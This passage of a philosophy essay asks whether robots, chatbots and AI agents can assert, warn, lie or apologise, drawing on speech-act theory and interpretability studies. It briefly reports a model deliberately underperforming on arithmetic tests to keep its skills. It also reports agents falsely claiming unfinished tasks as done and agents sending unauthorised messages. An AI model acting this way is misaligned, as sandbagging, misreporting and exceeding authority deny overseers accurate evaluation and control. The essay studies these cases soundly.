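This excludes Traffic I and is probably what Green and Michel meant. The first premise now depends on RobotCop, and therefore on whether a machine like it would have objectives. The second premise also needs more support than RobotCop provides, because a communicative objective isn't enough by itself. Grice's man with the handkerchief has one but doesn't tell the detective anything.

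In a footnote on the handkerchief, Green and Michel suggest that the Missouri clerk differs from the man in that example because the clerk invokes the revenue department and its powers, which makes his act open. On this view, the institution serves the function that Grice gave to the reflexive part of the intention. But then authorisation alone isn't enough. Suppose the police authorise RobotCop to slow a driver down by letting him "overhear" a radio message about ice on the road. RobotCop has the authority and the objective, but it hasn't told the driver about the ice, because he thinks he is eavesdropping, much like the observer in Strawson's counterexample. The repaired premise gives the right result only if "as proxies" means openly as proxies.

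### What authorisation adds

Suppose the police department withdraws RobotCop's authority at midnight, but nobody switches it off. Five minutes later, it stops a driver, fines him €20 and tells him there is black ice round the next bend. The fine is invalid because only an authorised officer can impose one. But the remark about the ice is as useful as it would have been before midnight, and it seems just as much a warning. A passing cyclist could have given the same warning without anyone's permission.

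The fine therefore depends almost entirely on authorisation, and a system like Traffic I could deliver one just as effectively. The warning depends more on whether RobotCop was trying to make the driver aware of the ice. After midnight it has no institution to make its purpose open, so on Strawson's account it would also need the driver to recognise what it was trying to do. Green and Michel's argument doesn't apply to a machine speaking for itself, but because their conditions for speech acts are sufficient rather than necessary, they can accept that such a machine might give a warning.

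Authorisation also provides somebody to hold responsible. Green and Michel say that a person who asserts something becomes committed to its truth, and others can accuse her of error if it is false. Before midnight, a driver who made a long detour to avoid ice that wasn't there could complain to the police, but after midnight it is hard to say who was committed to the remark's truth. Someone who thinks that assertion requires a responsible party could therefore call RobotCop's remark a warning but not an assertion, though that is awkward when the remark is "There's black ice round the next bend."

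In 2007, Green proposed a definition that gives commitment a larger role. As Witek explains it, a speaker means something with a certain force if she acts intending to make it knowable that she is committed to it in that way, and to make this intention manifest. This definition may suit proxies better than Grice's analysis does. The Missouri clerk makes it knowable that the state is committed to its figures, whatever he wants the taxpayer to believe. But Green's definition still requires an intention, so it doesn't cover a machine that has neither intentions nor objectives.

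Something can still be missing when a principal answers for what its proxy says. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* treats Nickel's proposal and Green and Michel's as attempts to fill a gap in responsibility by looking to the machine's owner, and emphasises that the entitlements and commitments in speech hold between particular speakers. A driver who says "You told me there was ice!" is addressing RobotCop, but the only party that owes him an answer is a department he has never spoken to. People put up with this when a receptionist gives them the wrong room number, but a receptionist can also be embarrassed, apologise and be more careful next time.

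Even if Traffic I performs no speech act, the driver has still been fined. Nickel can easily say that the municipality fined him, since on his account the letter's force comes from the municipality. Green and Michel have more difficulty. They say that a government committed to demanding a sum is only loosely speaking demanding it until a proxy turns the commitment into a speech act. If Traffic I can't do that, it's unclear when anybody demanded the €50. They could answer that the municipality demanded it in advance from anyone the cameras might catch, but they don't allow a conditional speech act to do that much.

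The roadside system could be like either machine. If a flood sensor only triggers a recording, the highway authority has warned the driver through a loudspeaker, just as the municipality fined its driver through a letter. If the system represents the driver's stopping as a goal, aims to make him understand the danger, and openly speaks for the authority, the repaired argument implies that it has warned him on the authority's behalf. It does not follow in either case that the system has warned him on its own account.

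### Convention and lying

Green and Michel consider the objection that their argument succeeds too easily. Almost anything can serve as a proxy in a conventional act, and some conventional acts don't depend on what anyone intends. Their example is the Sunni Muslim practice in which a husband divorces his wife by saying "talaq" three times in front of her. The objection is that RobotCop may perform speech acts only in this undemanding way. Green and Michel reply that warning and asserting don't depend on such conventions, and that RobotCop can do both.

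This is right about warnings in general, but the only warning Green and Michel describe RobotCop giving is the official caution a driver gets instead of a fine, which a passing cyclist couldn't give. A storm warning would have been a better example, since RobotCop also follows the weather forecast. It would also show that the reply depends on RobotCop's having objectives, because no procedure makes its words a warning about the weather.

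Another objection is that only something that can lie can assert. Lying is immoral, and machines can't be morally assessed, except as a way of assessing their makers. So machines can't lie, and therefore can't assert. Green and Michel reply that the rule against lying regulates assertion but isn't part of what assertion is, just as there could be traffic without traffic laws. A community could make assertions without having a moral rule against lying. It might need some norm against lying, but that could be a conversational one, like Grice's maxim not to say what one believes to be false.

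They then challenge the premise that lying is immoral. If it covers all possible lies, they think it is false, since such a community is possible. If it covers only actual lies, it doesn't apply to RobotCop, which doesn't exist. The second half of this reply is weak, because anyone who thinks that actual lies are wrong will probably think that a lie told by a newly built RobotCop would be wrong too. Green and Michel do better when they deny that a liar must be open to moral blame. They also cite experiments by Markus Kneer, who found that people will say that a machine has lied and even that it acted immorally. But this is evidence about how people talk and doesn't show that machines can lie, since people also say that clouds warn of rain.

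Green and Michel offer RobotCop's capacity to lie as further evidence that it performs speech acts. They imagine that when a driver disputes the charge, a random generator sometimes makes RobotCop reply that its radar recorded him at 10 km/h over the limit, whether or not it believes this. They got the idea from the Volkswagen cars that masked their emissions during tests, though they don't claim that the cars lied. But they define lying as asserting something one doesn't believe. We would have to know that RobotCop makes assertions before we could tell that it lies, so the example can't help to show that it makes them. The example also fails to give Williams what he wanted, because although the random generator breaks the direct route from what the machine believes to what it says, the machine still doesn't decide to deceive anybody.

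### Machines that say sorry

Green and Michel doubt that their strategy works for every kind of speech act. To apologise sincerely, a speaker must feel regret or remorse, and to sympathise sincerely, she must feel sympathy. A machine without conscious experience can't feel these emotions, so any apology it made would be insincere. Some people may accept such an apology without thinking about this, but those who do think about it will refuse it.

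An insincere apology can still be an apology, just as, for Austin, a promise made in bad faith is still a promise. So the argument shows at most that these machines can't apologise sincerely. They also overlook their own account of proxies. When a railway clerk apologises on behalf of the company for a cancelled train, nobody checks whether she feels remorse, and the company has no feelings. Passengers judge the apology by whether the company admits the fault, gives refunds and runs the next train. If the clerk can deliver such an apology, it's hard to see why a machine with the same authority couldn't.

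Sympathy is harder to delegate to a program. Nickel imagines one that writes to a patient after a cancer test, "We are sorry to deliver bad news," and leaves her to infer the result. The message could succeed in telling her the result, since she will understand it and the hospital will stand by it. But it is worth something as an expression of sympathy only if someone at the hospital does feel sorry for her, and the program may have sent it before anyone there had read her result.

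## Large language models as a test of the two views, 2020–2026

Green and Michel's robot officer was imaginary, but within a year of their paper millions of people were talking to real chatbots. Most of these run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then usually train the models further on people's ratings of their answers. If communicative acts require conscious intention, a chatbot without experience performs none, however well it plans its sentences. Whether it performs any if objectives are enough depends on what the model represents and how it uses those representations.

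### Octopuses, parrots and Swahili

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey with them. On this definition, understanding an utterance requires getting from the expression to the intent, and text contains only expressions.

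In Bender and Koller's example, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts it and answers in place of one of them. The octopus handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. A current chatbot would do better, because its training text includes a good deal about bears. That counts against Bender and Koller's prediction, but not against their definition, since advice can be good without any intent behind it.

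In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" and wrote that the models' text "is not grounded in communicative intent". Green replies that this may show that the models don't mean anything by their words, but it doesn't show that the words are meaningless. He relies on Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as parts of a language with a grammar. Without knowing any Swahili, Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. He has still uttered a sentence that means the dog barks, and it may even be true. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar had nothing to do with how it fell. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

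In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch objects that even a phatic act requires an intention. Austin said that the speaker must utter the words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, so a monkey that makes a noise like "go" performs no phatic act. Koch takes Austin's phrase to mean that the speaker must intend the words to belong to the vocabulary. He and Green both assume for the sake of argument that models have no intentions, so on Koch's reading models perform no phatic acts. He still thinks the names in a chatbot's text refer to people and places. In his view, a person keeps a name's reference by intending to use it as others have, and a model keeps it because its makers designed it to continue the usage in its training text.

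But if design can replace intention in using a name, it's hard to see why it can't in a phatic act. A cough that sounds like "go" resembles an English word by accident, whereas a model's output is English because of how people trained it. Koch could fairly answer that Green would then be relying on the sort of design claim that he had criticised. Either way, someone who reads "The bridge is out" on a screen can take the words in their ordinary sense.

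Green stays neutral on whether models perform illocutionary acts such as warning. His argument couldn't settle the question, because an actor who says "The bridge is out" on stage also performs a phatic act but doesn't warn anybody.

### Goals of one's own

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) cite several philosophers who deny that chatbots have the intentions that speech requires. One of them, Reto Gubelmann, argues that speaking is an action, that actions require intentions, and that language models have none. He tests whether a system has intentions by asking whether we can sensibly distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate error. If ChatGPT gives someone hopeless advice about hunting deer, we conclude that it malfunctioned and don't wonder whether it was trying to save the deer. He thinks RobotCop fails the same test. A human officer can misread a number plate or deliberately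 write down the wrong one, but RobotCop's network can only predict well or badly.

Gubelmann explains this with a distinction he takes from Kant. Even a single-celled organism works to keep itself alive, so it has a goal that nobody gave it. An artefact's behaviour may also serve a goal, but that goal belongs to the people who make and use it.

The test is a good one, but models no longer clearly fail it. In December 2024, the research organisation Apollo Research reported that it had given arithmetic questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The model normally got nearly all of them right, but it got most of them wrong after reading a document stating that a score above 50% would lead developers to remove its arithmetic skills. It could still do the sums, so "malfunction" is a poor description of what happened.

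Gubelmann could reply that any aim the model had came from its training or its instructions. But requiring a goal to have a particular origin is different from requiring a goal, and it seems too strict for speech. In Nickel's example, eight-year-old Lisa is buying flour only because her father sent her, and she still intends the shopkeeper to understand her. Lisa also has goals that nobody gave her, such as staying alive and getting home for tea, but showing that she needs them to ask for flour would take a further argument.

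### Something to lose

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose argument Williams and Bayne report, accept that further training can give a model's sentences the function of being true. They think that asserting also requires a speaker whom others can sanction for breaking the rules of assertion. This involves three conditions:

1. Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
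3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to that. Butlin and Viebahn think current models fail the third condition, that a loss of credibility must be bad for the system. They compare these models to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but it would be odd to say that anyone had punished it or that it had asserted anything. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to meet the third.

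The third condition is open to doubt. A dying man who no longer cares about his reputation may tell his nurse that he hid a key under the clock, and he has surely made an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he still cares how people will remember him, or that he belongs to a practice in which speakers normally have something to lose. But if belonging to the practice is enough for him, they need to explain why it isn't enough for a chatbot.

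In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) also looks for something that models would need to have at stake, but his argument is about respect. He uses "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge when all goes well, by giving their word in a joint inquiry. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker gives proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and acts accordingly. Almotahari calls this "discursive respect".
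2. In an activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who has this respect for us is owed it in return, or we would be taking advantage of them.
3. We don't owe it to language models. If I walk off while you are in the middle of a sentence, I owe you an explanation, but if I close a chatbot's window while it is answering, I owe it nothing.
4. So models don't have this respect for us and aren't cooperative speakers.
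5. Assertion requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So models can't assert anything.

We do seem to owe the chatbot nothing when we close the window, but this has a simpler explanation than the one Almotahari needs. Perhaps we owe it nothing because closing the window does it no harm, which tells us little about how it weighs our goals. Almotahari himself suggests that models lack a certain vulnerability, since disrespect can't make them feel small as it can a person. His argument requires that anything without this vulnerability also lacks the relevant respect, but the definition in the first step doesn't imply that.

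Almotahari's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. He accepts that very young children don't assert things in his sense, because adults have to manage conversations with them. But a three-year-old who sees a car coming and shouts "Car!" has clearly warned her father. So a chatbot might be able to warn people even if it can't assert things in Almotahari's sense. He also says his argument is compatible with models having beliefs and other attitudes.

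### Make-believe and half-speech

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots have no communicative intentions and follow no conventions, and that on the leading theories their text is therefore meaningless. He argues that people who treat the text as meaningful aren't simply confused, because they are playing a game of make-believe. An actor playing Brutus can use a banana as a dagger to stab Caesar, whatever the farmer intended when he grew it. In the same way, a chatbot's text can serve as a prop in a game in which somebody is talking to us.

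Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it. He attributed this to delusion. Mallory thinks she was more likely imagining a therapist while knowing that there wasn't one. People can also learn real facts through make-believe, as when someone finds an Italian town on a map after being told that it lies on the arch of the boot.

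Williams and Bayne object that on this view a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. A more practical difficulty is that someone who gets an email from a chatbot and thinks a person wrote it isn't playing a game. Mallory allows that some people are deluded about chatbots, but his theory doesn't explain how the email affected them.

Williams and Bayne put chatbots between speakers and non-speakers. A toddler whose parents ask what she did today may answer "Zoo!" She only partly understands words, other minds and the rules for telling people things, so it's unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, and think that chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with different strengths. A chatbot knows far more words than a toddler, can defend what it says, and often withdraws a claim when someone shows that it's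 false.

They have two reasons for preferring this to treating chatbots as proxies. First, a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious principal. Second, following Butlin and Viebahn, they distinguish a proxy who only passes on the principal's words by reading out a script from one who decides how to speak for the principal. The latter makes assertions about what the principal thinks, so she needs all the abilities that any other speaker needs.

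Green and Michel had doubted that anything could be a speech act "in part, or to some degree". They may be right about acts even if Williams and Bayne are right about abilities. A child who is still learning to walk can take a real step. Similarly, a chatbot's ability to assert things could be uneven, but on a given occasion it would still either have told someone that a mushroom is safe or not. Saying that it partly told them would be of little use to someone about to eat the mushroom.

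These philosophers ask for different things, and only some of the things they ask for have much to do with experience:

| View | What a full speaker needs | Where consciousness comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Gubelmann | Goals of its own | It isn't what the argument rests on |
| Butlin and Viebahn | Something to lose by being unreliable | One of two likely ways to have interests |
| Almotahari | Standing to be owed respect | Probably needed to be hurt by disrespect |
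| Mallory | Intentions, and conventions it can follow | It plays no part |
| Williams and Bayne | Understanding, attitudes and a grasp of norms | They set Searle's argument about it aside |

Most of the dispute has been about agency and accountability. A philosopher who thinks that all content comes from experience would reject chatbot speech for a more basic reason, and evidence about a model's planning or reliability wouldn't change that view.

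### Whether the models have objectives

An objective is a represented aim that guides what a system does. Since 2023, researchers have been able to look for such representations inside language models and alter them to see what changes.

Williams and Bayne describe work by Eric Todd and colleagues, who found internal states in language models that stand for a task, such as translating into Spanish or finding a word's opposite. The researchers could start or stop the task across many different texts by adding or blocking such a state. Williams and Bayne compare these states to intentions because the states guide what the model does. They also describe a study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found activity in two models that tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true. Both findings support the view that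 models have something like attitudes, but a state that stands for "find the opposite" isn't yet an aim about a listener.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a clearer case of a model working towards something. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had broken its internal activity into features, which are patterns that stand for recognisable things. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although that doesn't rhyme. In a test on 25 poems, inserting a word this way made the line end with that word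 about 70% of the time.

Bennett wanted this kind of evidence about animals. If the researchers change the target word, the words leading up to it change too, so the model seems to represent a word it hasn't reached and to choose earlier words to suit it. But this aim concerns only the text, and a model could plan every rhyme in a poem without representing anything about the reader.

Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether a model can distinguish its own words from words inserted by someone else. Lindsey gave the model a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall and asked for the first word that came to mind, then filled in "bread" as the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey artificially activated the model's representation of bread at a point before the answer, the model was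 more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Activating an unrelated word didn't have this effect.

The written conversation was the same in both conditions, so the model must have been using something about its earlier internal state. This is a modest form of access, and it may only be a check on how well the word fits what was active before, which falls short of knowing what one intended. It was also unreliable in a related test, where Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named a planted concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. People aren't perfectly reliable either, as the Swedish experiment with swapped colour words showed.

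In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues applied the idea of a global workspace to language models. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the mind consists of many specialised processes and a workspace of limited size, whose contents are available to all of them at once. Such availability is close to what Block describes as access consciousness. If a model had an aim in such a workspace, it could use that aim to reason, choose words and answer questions about what it was doing. Some defenders of Baars's theory think that having a conscious experience is just having something in the workspace. But a workspace in a machine would give someone a reason to think the machine had experiences only if they already accepted that theory.

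The same limit applies to the results on the rhymes and the planted word. They are evidence about what a model represents and what it can use or report, but they would be just as likely if the model had no conscious experience.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

A speaker also has to know what a speech act commits her to. In 1942, G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, and she then denies that she does. The same words aren't absurd if she is reading the first half from a card.

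In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise that it is odd to assert something and then deny believing it. They tested eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. They took 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed" and gave each one three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" and "but it isn't". The models had to say whether a speaker who said each sentence made sense. Overall, they accepted the "that's okay" sentences most often and the contradictions least often, with the denials of belief (Moore's sentences) in between, as people do. Rewording the sentences without changing their meaning didn't make any family of models accept them more often.

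In another version, Robin is a pupil who reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds her own comment, "but I don't believe that". The models were now much more willing to accept the sentence:

| Sentence | Change when models reasoned first | Change when they answered at once |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, with the first half on the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| Harmless sentence | +6 points | +15 points |
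| Moore's sentence, with the first half not on the worksheet | −4 points | +10 points |

So the models were mostly responding to whether Robin was asserting the statement or reading it out.

Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models arrive at these answers. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical theory in which a listener works out a speaker's situation by considering what she would say in each possible situation. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, thinks this sort of framework suits language models better than Grice's, which relies on assumptions about human speakers. Its rule for the listener is:

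Listener(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × Speaker(sentence | situation)

When Robin says a sentence, the probability that she is in a certain situation is proportional to how likely that situation was before she spoke, multiplied by how likely she would be to say the sentence in it. If she would never say the sentence there, the second factor is zero, and a listener should rule that situation out.

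The researchers described 12 situations and asked each model separately for the two halves of this calculation. In one situation, Robin has checked that a glass skywalk is safe, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. Most of the models said that Robin wouldn't say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it", and would just say that it isn't safe. But when asked to explain why she might have said that sentence, the same models allowed that she could be in this situation. Depending on the model family, the models made this kind of mistake in 27% to 58% of the cases where it was possible when they reasoned first, and in 2% to 34% when they answered at once.

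The models' written reasoning suggests why. When the models were given Moore's sentence without a context, they rejected it in about 70% of their chains of reasoning by citing a rule, such as the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. In the 1,741 chains the researchers collected, no model used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

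That may be too harsh, because people can also follow a rule without being able to derive it, and the researchers didn't give people the 12-situation test. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning needn't reflect how it reached its answer, and that larger models might do better. More importantly, the questions were all about Robin, and a model could know what a norm requires of Robin without following it, just as an anthropologist can know what a vow commits villagers to without having taken it. The study is good evidence that models represent a norm of assertion, but it doesn't show whether they hold themselves to it.

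### An email to a photographer

Suppose Anna wants to put a stranger's photograph of the broken bridge on her village's website. She gives Claude Haiku 5.5 software that lets it search the web and send messages from her email account, and asks it to get the photographer's permission. It writes to him: "I am an AI assistant writing on behalf of Anna. She would like to use your photograph of the bridge on Mill Lane. May she?"

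On Green and Michel's account, as repaired in the discussion of RobotCop, the agent has made a request if it speaks openly as Anna's proxy, stays within what Anna has committed herself to, and has a communicative objective. The agent clearly meets the first two conditions.

Agents like this often write notes to themselves, such as "Get permission for the photograph", which helps the case that they have objectives. Such a note is a representation in the form of a command, which RobotCop's network might not contain. As with RobotCop, we would also need to know what the agent does when things go wrong. If the photographer replies "Which photograph?", the agent should send him a link. If he seems to think that Anna is selling something, it should explain. Once he has said yes, it should stop asking. If an agent did all this, and adjusted suitably when Anna changed the note to name a different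 photograph, we would have as much reason to attribute an objective to it as to RobotCop. Current agents can do these things, though they sometimes lose track of a task or report that they have finished it when they haven't.

Green and Michel's account of verbal signalling covers the statement "She would like to use your photograph" but not the question "May she?" However, a request for permission makes Grice's reflexive condition easier to meet. The photographer can't give permission unless he realises that someone is asking for it, so an agent seeking his permission has a reason to try to make him recognise what it wants, and it does so in plain words.

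If the agent offered the photographer €200 that Anna had never mentioned, it would no longer be speaking for her. In 2026, AI agents did send messages that nobody had authorised, and a proxy account doesn't cover those. Someone who thinks objectives are enough for speech acts could still say that the agent had made its own offer. But the agent has no €200, so it would be unclear who was going to pay the photographer.

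### Lying robots

In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer studied how laypeople judge machines that mislead. He gave participants stories in which either a human or a robot tells someone something in order to deceive. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot intended to deceive, lied, and was to blame as they were to say so of the human.

They might have been speaking loosely, as people do when they say that a printer is refusing to cooperate. Kneer and Michael Stuart tested this possibility in another study published in 2021. They asked 513 people about a human, a company or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Judgements of blame and of what the agent knew were similar for all three. Participants could say that the robot only "knew" about the risk, in inverted commas, but mostly they didn't. Oddly, people blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than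 when it didn't. Kneer and Stuart suggest that participants were reluctant to excuse the humans responsible.

These studies are fairly good evidence that the ordinary notion of a lie isn't restricted to humans. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't require consciousness, because some participants may have imagined that the robot had experiences. A more direct test would ask the same people whether the robot felt anything and see whether those who said no still called it a liar.

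### Commitments without a bearer

In 2024, Kneer and Markus Christen reported that people in the United States, Japan and Germany were willing to hold an autonomous weapon responsible for a war crime, and partly excused the humans involved. Similarly, a company could escape blame for a chatbot's false statement because its customers blame the chatbot instead.

The argument that chatbots leave a gap in responsibility starts from the commitments speakers normally make to each other. If a travel agent promises a customer a refund, the customer can hold her to it. A chatbot that offers the same refund can't pay it, and little happens to the chatbot if the customer never gets the money. The company that runs it may never have approved the statement, and the customer only asked a question. So either nobody bears the commitment, or there is no commitment, in which case it is doubtful that anyone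 made a promise. Nickel had already allowed in 2013 that responsibility for a machine's words might lie "with nobody at all".

A Canadian case came close to testing this. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages.

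The Moffatt decision seems obviously right, and it shows that a court can hold a business responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. It doesn't show that the airline asserted what the chatbot told Moffatt, since a company can also be liable for a faulty machine that produces no language. The decision also offers little help when no business provides the chatbot. Suppose a person runs a freely available model on her own computer and asks it about a mushroom she has picked. If it answers that the mushroom is deadly and she throws it away, she has benefited as she would from a warning, and it hardly matters that nobody takes responsibility for the answer. But if she falls ill after it answers that the mushroom is safe, there may be nobody who told her it was safe.
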